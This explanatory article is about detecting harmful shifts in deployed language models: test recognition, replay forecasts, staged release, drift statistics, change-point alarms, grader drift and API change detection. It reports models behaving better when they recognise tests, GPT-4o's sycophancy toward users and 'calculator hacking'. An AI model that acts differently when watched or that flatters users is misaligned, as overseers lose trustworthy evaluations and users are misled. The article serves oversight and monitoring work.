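An update can change both how often a model misbehaves and how often it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If the old version otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time and recognises 20% of its tests, it will misbehave in 0.8% of them. If the new version otherwise misbehaves 1.5% of the time and recognises 60% of its tests, it will misbehave in only 0.6% of them, so the update looks like an improvement even though the model has become worse. Real models are less extreme, since they sometimes misbehave in tests they recognise,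 but a developer who compares versions should check whether the recognition rate has changed.

### Changes judged too small to test

Developers don't run every test on every change. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it made no advance announcement and gave too little detail in the release notes. Afterwards it concluded that "There’s no such thing as a ‘small’ launch". A small change also caused problems for Anthropic in 2026, when a few lines limiting answer length in Claude Code's prompt made the code it wrote worse.

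Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the reverse was true for the kinds that changed most. This suggests that release-day test results go out of date fairly quickly. They could not separate the effects of system-prompt edits and other adjustments from those of changes in what people asked, so the edits may not have caused the variation.

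Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower a 90% success rate by 0.3 points, the total loss is three points. Detecting one of these steps would take about 159,000 answers per version, while detecting the full three-point drop would take about 1,800. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it will probably miss the decline. Also comparing each version with one from a year earlier makes the decline easy to find, as long as the old version is still available.

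### What do current rules require after an update?

The most specific rules are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter came from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Providers can rely on the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, so it doesn't apply to a shop that builds an assistant on such a model.

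A provider that signs the code writes a Model Report, which explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers
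- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- evidence that the earlier evaluations don't reflect real conditions

If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The provider can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. It must also run lighter tests at points that it chooses and justifies. These points may depend on time, training, user access or other factors. The code also requires an updated report on each of the provider's most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe or safer.

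CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as requiring the full process before a "significant update" of an existing model. That matches the text, but the provider initially decides whether an update is significant.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies the code to the company's own models in somewhat weaker wording. One of its examples of a reason to update a report is that further training has materially changed the model's "capabilities". The code's equivalent example also mentions "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI's section on updates doesn't repeat the requirement to finish the assessment before releasing a deliberate change, and says only that the company "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

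Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. It publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It prepares the same analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

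| | Main trigger for a new assessment | Deadline | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | A material change that undermines the reasons for accepting the risks | Before release, if the change is deliberate | Systemic |
| OpenAI | The same in outline, with examples limited to capabilities, riskier uses and incidents | Not stated, apart from a six-monthly check | Systemic and catastrophic |
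| Anthropic | A significantly more capable model | With public release, or within 30 days for internal models | Catastrophic |

The limits in the last column matter most for ordinary users. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. In the GPT-4o update, further training changed what the model tended to do, which resembles one of the EU code's examples. But OpenAI could have argued, probably correctly, that flattery didn't affect any systemic risk. The rules would be even less likely to cover an update that made a model worse at following formats or reading returns policies.

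OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised ten days before the GPT-4o update, also concerns capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's later decision to rewrite the framework had little to do with everyday behaviour. The company announced the rewrite in August 2026 after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

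In its postmortem on the GPT-4o case, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. This is the promise that comes closest to covering a repeat of the case, but it is voluntary and outsiders can't easily check it. A business that depends on a model therefore has to decide for itself when to test again. The safest rule is to rerun at least a short set of tests whenever it learns of a change to the model, prompt, settings or tools.

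### What targeted evaluations do well

Targeted evaluations are still worth running, because a fixed set of questions lets a developer repeat the same test later, compare models on equal terms, and examine one property closely.

Targeted tests can also be far more sensitive than a random sample. In the earlier example, a failure rises from 0.4% to 0.9% of all messages. If it occurs only in the 2% of messages that ask for personal advice, its rate among those messages rises from 20% to 45%. By the same formula, a test of only these messages needs about 50 answers per version to detect the rise, compared with 4,050 from general traffic. A small sycophancy test could therefore have been enough to stop the GPT-4o update, if someone had written one and made passing it a condition of release.

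Targeted tests are close to essential for very rare and very serious failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. If testers suspect such a failure, they can create the dangerous situation directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for these risks. It estimates that in the company's experiments, the replay method could not measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000.

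Targeted tests are poor at predicting how often something will happen in general use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven cases, about as often as chance, while replayed conversations did so in twelve. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because prompts chosen for having made earlier models misbehave don't represent general use, and the next model may fail on different ones.

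### Are replayed conversations a better test?

Replaying past conversations addresses several of the reasons evaluations miss problems. The inputs come from recent traffic, developers can easily add more of them, and the model seldom labels the conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

OpenAI emphasises the method's accuracy. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour forecast at 10 cases per 100,000 might really occur 15 times or about 7 times. Across three models, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly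 will correlate well.

A better baseline is the simplest forecast, that each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows how often the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was more accurate than this baseline.

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Actual rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
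| Actual rate changed less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

Across all 20 kinds, replaying hundreds of thousands of conversations was no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). OpenAI stresses the second row, arguing that large changes matter most. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. The row also favours the replay method because, by definition, a forecast of no change is wrong there by at least a factor of 1.5.

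Replay is still useful because it usually got the direction of large changes right, whereas always forecasting no change would give developers no warning. But a single alarming forecast may result from the test setup, as with the calculator-hacking error, so developers should investigate it before cancelling a release.

Because of privacy choices and technical limits, the study also excluded business accounts, the API, conversations with attachments and users who had opted out of having their data used. Replay generates only one reply to each conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to it. Replay also depends on old conversations, which contain no requests for a feature that doesn't exist yet.

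Agents add another difficulty, because a new model that replays an agent's work could delete real files or send real emails. In a separate test with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had no further information, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services raised the figure to 49.5%. At 50%, the judge would be unable to tell simulated sessions from real ones. A stronger judge might still have found differences.

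The appliance shop would need a similar precaution if it replayed last month's chats through a new version of the model. It could use its real system prompt and settings, but it should connect the model to a pretend refund system. Otherwise, the test would refund customers a second time.

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection used in LENS. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat test correctly predicted which would misbehave less. That is better than chance but not good enough to decide a release. A newer public collection might do better.

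### Broader audits

A forecast covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already listed, while an audit is meant to find new ones. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit over replayed conversations and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

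One success is encouraging but limited evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. Finding such behaviour also often depends on reading the model's reasoning, which in this case showed it using the browser to do sums. If future models show less of their reasoning, similar audits may find less. Nobody has shown that the audit would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which appeared in warm, fluent answers that someone reading quickly might well have approved.

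Human testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o, but their impressions were vague, and a company that stopped a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. It would have been more practical for OpenAI to treat the unease as a hypothesis, run both versions on a few dozen conversations where agreement would be harmful, and count how often each agreed. A broad audit is good at suggesting what to test, and a targeted evaluation can then measure it.

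### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives the update to a few users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This tests the real system on real traffic, which removes most differences between the test and actual use.

The GPT-4o case shows that testing an update on a small group of users first isn't enough. The update passed its A/B test because OpenAI was measuring approval, which was the wrong measure, and adding more users would only have made it more precise. OpenAI has since planned an optional "alpha" phase before some releases for people who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers may describe problems that a thumbs-up button can't capture, but they are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, so their requests will differ from everyone else's.

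The first stage of a rollout is more informative if the developer grades the model's replies directly. In the last step of their method, Williams and colleagues run the same automatic graders on real conversations after release and compare the results with the forecast. A developer could do this while only a small share of users has the update, and stop the rollout if the real rates are much worse than predicted. Fast rollback also matters. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and could restore it in about a day, which limited the harm from a mistake that its tests had missed.

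Smaller operators have less traffic to learn from. If the appliance shop received 2,000 messages a day and sent a tenth of them to the new version, it would need two to three weeks to detect a rise in failures from 0.4% to 0.9%. Replaying 4,050 old messages through both versions would take an afternoon, so the shop should probably do that first and use the staged release to look for problems that wouldn't show up in old messages.

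## How can an operator tell which kind of shift has occurred?

Replaying old messages through two versions of a model shows how the versions differ, but the problem may come from customers' new messages. To find out, an operator has to compare old and new messages as well as the two versions.

### Four runs

The operator runs two samples of inputs, one from the time of testing and one from current traffic, through both the old and new versions of the model. The four success rates go into the formula that split the appliance shop's loss into an input effect and an update effect.

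| Comparison | What it isolates | Result at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: new inputs against old inputs | The change in inputs | −7.0 points |
| New inputs: new version against old version | The update, for today's customers | −1.6 points |
| Old inputs: new version against old version | The update, for the requests in the test | +0.8 points |

The old version's run on the old inputs is also a control, because it should score about the same today as on release day. If it doesn't, the grading, the settings or the serving software has probably changed, and the operator should fix that before interpreting the other comparisons.

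Some differences will be due to chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this baseline variation by running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times. It excluded refusals and errors, but an operator should keep them because they may be what customers are complaining about. An operator can get the same baseline with little extra work by running one version twice, as in Kaplan's null test.

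The replay should also reuse the documents the search originally returned, or a change in the documents will look like a change in the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that the provider's model, the prompt template and the retrieval data can all change while the operator's own code stays the same. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a simultaneous change of model and prompt as the riskiest case, and recommends testing each change alone before testing both together. With old and new versions of the model, the prompt and the inputs, a full comparison takes eight runs instead of four.

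All these scores depend on a list of correct answers. When the shop cut its return period, some replies that had been right became wrong, and four runs graded with the old list would not reveal the change. The operator can check for concept shift by grading one set of saved replies twice, with the old list and the current one. This needs no new runs, but somebody has to know that the correct answers have changed.

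### When the old version is gone

After a provider retires a model, nobody can run the old version on new inputs. The shop could still compare the two versions on the test messages by using the replies it saved from the old one, but that comparison makes the update look like an improvement.

If the shop saved the old scores by type of request, it can estimate how the old version would do on current traffic by weighting each score by that type's share of today's messages. This works only if the new hard requests are about as hard as the old ones, and it doesn't work for questions about the Otter, which have no old scores.

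Logs from just before the update are another substitute. If the provider switched models on a Tuesday and the traffic changes slowly, Monday's messages resemble today's, and staff only have to grade the old version's logged replies. Better still, during the notice period before a shutdown, the shop can run the old version on fresh messages every month and keep the replies.

### The regression set and the behavioural drift statistic

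A regression set automates part of this comparison. The operator chooses a fixed set of messages, with their documents and settings, saves the model's replies, and repeats the run after every known change and at regular intervals in between. The regular runs matter because, as *AI Assurance* notes, monitoring that records only errors and response times will miss a slight decline in the model's quality.

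Grading every reply is expensive, so it helps to look first at what kind of reply the system gave. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a behavioural drift statistic for two successive versions:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If the new version produces a different type of outcome for 30 of 1,000 requests, D is 3%. Staff can then compare the old and new outputs for those 30 requests and decide which changes are improvements.

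The shop can do this calculation without knowing the right answers, so it can also use this week's messages if both versions are available. The shop does need a baseline for how often two runs of the same version disagree. If 4% of messages are borderline and the assistant refuses each of them half the time, two such runs will disagree on 2% of messages.

Abbas and colleagues propose the statistic without testing it, and they acknowledge that its main weakness is missing changes from one answer to another. An assistant that switches from "30 days" to "14 days" has answered both times, so D stays at zero. They recommend also scoring correctness and adding a fresh set of shifted inputs to the permanent regression set. A fixed set alone can reveal model drift but not new topics, new users or new attacks.

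### Training a classifier to separate old from new inputs

An operator can check for a change in the inputs by mixing old and new messages, training a classifier on half of them to tell which are new, and testing it on the other half. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random new message above a random old one. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. Distance measures such as MAUVE also give a single number, but with a classifier the operator can read the messages it ranks as most typical of the new traffic. If most of those contain "Otter" or a pasted invoice, the operator has a good idea of what changed.

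An operator can also use the classifier's output to correct old test results for covariate shift. With equal numbers of old and new messages, if c(x) is the estimated probability that message x is new, then c(x)/(1 − c(x)) estimates q(x)/p(x), the weight to apply to the old result for x.

This correction can fail when the classifier separates old and new inputs too well. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, trained such classifiers on the internal representations of four safety models. For three of them, the classifier separated old and new inputs perfectly, every weight fell to the minimum allowed, and the correction had no effect. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped with shifts over time, the only kind of shift on which Leong tested this remedy.

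A high AUC is therefore weak evidence of harm, since a new footer in the shop's chat form could produce one. A low AUC doesn't rule out harm, because even the best possible classifier would score only 0.5005 if one new message in a thousand were a refund trick and the rest resembled the old ones. The method also can't detect a change in the correct answer to a familiar question, or model drift when it uses only opening messages. Later messages partly respond to the assistant's replies, so a classifier trained on whole conversations might mistake a model update for a change in customers.

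### Raising an alarm as data arrive

The comparisons so far need a date that separates "old" data from "new". Online change-point detection estimates that date as the data arrive. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests applying this method to scores such as calibration, hallucination rates and refusal behaviour.

The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

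Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

Zₜ is the latest score, k is a level slightly above normal, and the alarm sounds when W passes a threshold h. Suppose refusals normally make up 2% of the shop's replies, and the shop sets k = 3 and h = 6. If the daily percentages are 2, 4, 2, 5, 6 and 5, then W is 0, 1, 0, 2, 5 and 7. The isolated 4% causes no alarm, but the sustained rise triggers one on day six. W was last at zero on day three, so the best estimate is that the change began on day four. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same rule to estimate where hostile text begins inside a single prompt.

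A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If refusals stayed at the average of the last three days, doubling h to 12 would move the alarm from the third day of the change to the sixth. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) derives the general result that the delay grows at most linearly with the threshold. Every detector involves this trade-off. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, at a 1% false-alarm rate, for detecting where a reply begins to contain invented material. Its learned detector took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught.

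Repeating a test with every new reply raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many properties does. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test used this way raised an alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses tests that work like a series of bets against "nothing has changed". If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average, so the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. An operator who raises an alarm only when the stake has grown that much can check as often as they like, and the risk of a false alarm stays at most 5%.

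The score an alarm monitors determines which shifts it can detect. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) ran several detectors on a stream of classification decisions. A CUSUM on the system's estimated risk of error raised an alarm in at least 97% of streams when the subject matter changed, but in none when only the frequency of the categories changed. A test on the predicted categories caught 95% to 99% of these frequency changes, after about 36 items. A courier strike would cause a frequency change at the shop, because each message about a lost parcel looks normal and only the number of them is unusual.

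Results from constructed streams probably overstate how well detectors work. Leong compared the latest 100 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed reference and detected 86.8% of shifts, with an average delay of about 40 inputs. But the shifted inputs were mostly harmful prompts and the reference inputs were benign, which makes the difference easy to detect. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the alarm was recalibrated on that traffic.

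### A few human labels and many machine labels

An alarm on inputs or refusals doesn't establish that answers have become worse. Somebody has to check the answers, and people are slow and expensive, while language models that grade other models' replies make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In its basic form, their estimate of the failure rate is

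(machine-labelled rate on unchecked replies) + (human rate − machine rate on checked replies)

Suppose a machine grader marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked replies as wrong. On another 100 replies that staff check, they find 15% wrong and the machine finds 10%. The estimated error rate is then 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. This correction removes the machine's bias on average, however bad the machine is. A better grader makes the estimate less noisy, and the method adjusts how heavily it relies on the machine as the data come in. Staff must check a random sample, because the correction will be wrong if they read only the chats that customers complained about.

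The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average failure rate since the start exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. To test it, Zhang, Cai and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answer questions from five benchmarks. From step 200 they added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had answered them incorrectly. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using human labels alone.

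That cuts the delay from 250 steps to 220, a useful but modest 12% reduction. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450. The experiments' default setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarms.

Averaging from the start also delays detection. If the failure rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the delay is a third of the time before the jump. After a year at 10%, the running average would take four months to pass the limit, even with perfect labels and constant traffic. An operator could restart the average every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

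This monitor measures harm from any source. Its reading would change if the questions got harder, if the model got worse, or if the return period changed and staff graded by the new policy. It can't show which of these happened.

### Detecting silent changes through an API

An operator can detect model drift directly by sending the same prompt repeatedly and checking whether the replies still come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical comparison of two samples. If the weights are public, the operator can compare the API with a private copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that ranks the API's reply among replies from the copy, typically 100 of them. If the two models match, every rank should be equally common.

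Long replies cost money, so newer methods use a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and records the log probabilities that the API reports for the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them over several requests from each period and measures how far the averages differ. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a gap that large.

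Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes using only the model's output. To find prompts where two possible first tokens are almost tied, they send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different answers. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears.

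Both papers tested their methods on small open models with deliberately subtle changes. An AUC of 0.9 here means a changed model got a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions, in the same study | 0.878 | $332 |
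| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | 0.9 | $2.20 |
| Best earlier output-only method, in the same study | 0.88 | $67 |

In real use, the log-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) over more than four months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. None of the four providers asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. The output-only method found 8 lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

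The 2025 study's records show no change from June to December 2025 in the GPT-4o snapshot that Liu later suspected of changing. Similar records from May and June 2026 would have been much better evidence than Liu's coupling scores.

Neither method works on every endpoint. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach reported log probabilities. The output-only method found near-ties at 78% of the endpoints tested. It also can't run as designed on models that don't accept a custom temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra.

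The tests may also miss faults that affect few requests. The output-only method sends 15 requests per check. If a routing bug sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong server, as one of Anthropic's did at first, the chance that a check includes an affected request is 1 − 0.992¹⁵, or about 11%. A positive result may come from new weights or just from different hardware, and it doesn't show whether customers will notice the change. The regression set is better for judging that, so it makes sense to run the cheap output-only test every hour and replay the regression set when it detects a change.

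| Instrument | New topics or users | Changed answers | New attacks | Model drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set | No | After regrading | No | Yes |
| Behavioural drift statistic | No | No | No | If the type of outcome changes |
| Input classifier | Yes | No | If common | No |
| Change-point detection | Depends on the score | Depends on the score | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
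| Human and machine labels | If harmful | If the labels are current | If common and harmful | If harmful |
| API test | No | No | No | Yes |

### A sudden rise in refusals

Suppose the share of messages that the shop's assistant refuses jumps from 2% to 6% in a week. The supplier may have made the model more cautious. People may be trying a new refund trick, which the assistant is refusing. Or trade customers may be asking for invoices in another company's name, a normal request in their business that the assistant misclassifies as fraud. The shop would complain to the supplier in the first case, leave the refusals alone in the second, and teach the assistant to help in the third.

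| Observation | Update | New attack | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when today's assistant gets last month's messages | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusals when the old version gets this week's messages | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Extra refusals that staff consider correct | Few | Most | Few |

The quickest check is to replay last month's messages through the current version. If refusals rise on messages that used to get answers, the new messages can't be the cause. If refusals stay at 2%, an update is less likely but still possible, because it may have affected only a kind of request that last month's messages don't contain. The operator can find out by running this week's messages through the old version. If it also refuses only 2% of them, the rise comes from the update and the new messages together, for example because the new version refuses pasted invoices and only trade customers paste them.

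Without the old version, the shop has to rely on timing. If trade customers had been getting answers to the same kind of request until the hour when an API test detected a change, the update would be the likely cause.

If the old version refuses just as often, staff have to read the refused messages to tell an attack from a new group of users. About a third of those messages would be expected at the normal 2% refusal rate, so a random sample of 30 should contain about 20 of the extra ones. If most are attempts to get money dishonestly, the assistant is working as intended. In their work on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues suggest also checking the logs for signs such as repeated attempts to get past a refusal, invisible characters and an unusually high number of tokens per character. An invoice full of part numbers may also break into many tokens, so the last sign needs careful interpretation.

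A count of refusals includes only the attacks that failed. Even if the extra refusals are all correct, the shop should check whether the number of refund codes has also risen, in case attacks with another wording are succeeding.

### What can mislead the diagnosis

Many alarms will come from harmless changes. Customers ask about fans in July and heaters in November, and an assistant that handles both well needs no repair. An operator can remove some of these alarms by adjusting for the season, but can only tell whether a shift did any harm by grading the assistant's answers.

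Grades often arrive too late to help much. Leong notes that correct labels for safety classifiers typically don't arrive in real time, so a periodic review may find a problem only after days or weeks. If the shop's accountants check refunds at the end of each month, a trick that starts early in the month can work for about four weeks. A faster signal, such as the number of codes issued per day, is less accurate but gives the shop a reason to check early.

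Privacy rules limit reading and storing chats. Abbas and colleagues propose a hard limit on how much private data a system sends or keeps beyond a permitted boundary, and sending chats to an outside grading model would count towards it. Deleting chats after 90 days would also remove the old inputs that the four runs need. Staff could write substitutes without names or order numbers, but tidy substitutes lack the typing errors and pasted tables of real messages. An input classifier would then separate them from new traffic because of their tidiness rather than a real shift, unless staff rewrote the new messages in the same way. Counts of topics and outcomes pose less privacy risk, so the shop can probably keep them for longer.

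The grader can also drift, because it is usually another company's model, accessed through an API. If it becomes stricter, the assistant appears to get worse. Li handles this with *anchors*, a fixed set of replies that people have already graded. The current grader repeatedly re-scores them alongside live traffic. Since the replies and human grades stay the same, only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and the human grades.

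Li tested this on two real changes. When a different Gemini model replaced the original grader, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, and the system never attributed it to the product. When a stricter prompt made the grader harsher and affected the main scores too, the system correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. Monitoring this way cost about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every reply.

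Anchors can't always show which kind of shift has occurred. If the product and the grader both seem to change within a set period, Li's rule is to attribute the change to the grader, since its scores can no longer be used to judge the product. A real fault in the product could then go unnoticed until somebody repairs the grader and scores the replies again. Concept shift can also make the anchors' human grades out of date. Once the shop allows only 14 days for returns, a grader that applies the new policy will disagree with human grades based on 30 days and look as if it has drifted.

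Overlapping shifts are hardest to separate when they begin on the same day, because timing can't distinguish them and every substitute for the old version becomes less reliable. The shop can't control when attackers or trade customers arrive, but it can choose when to change its system prompt and returns page and, until the shutdown date, when to move to a new model. Making these changes at least a week apart and replaying the regression set after each takes little effort and leaves fewer explanations to test.
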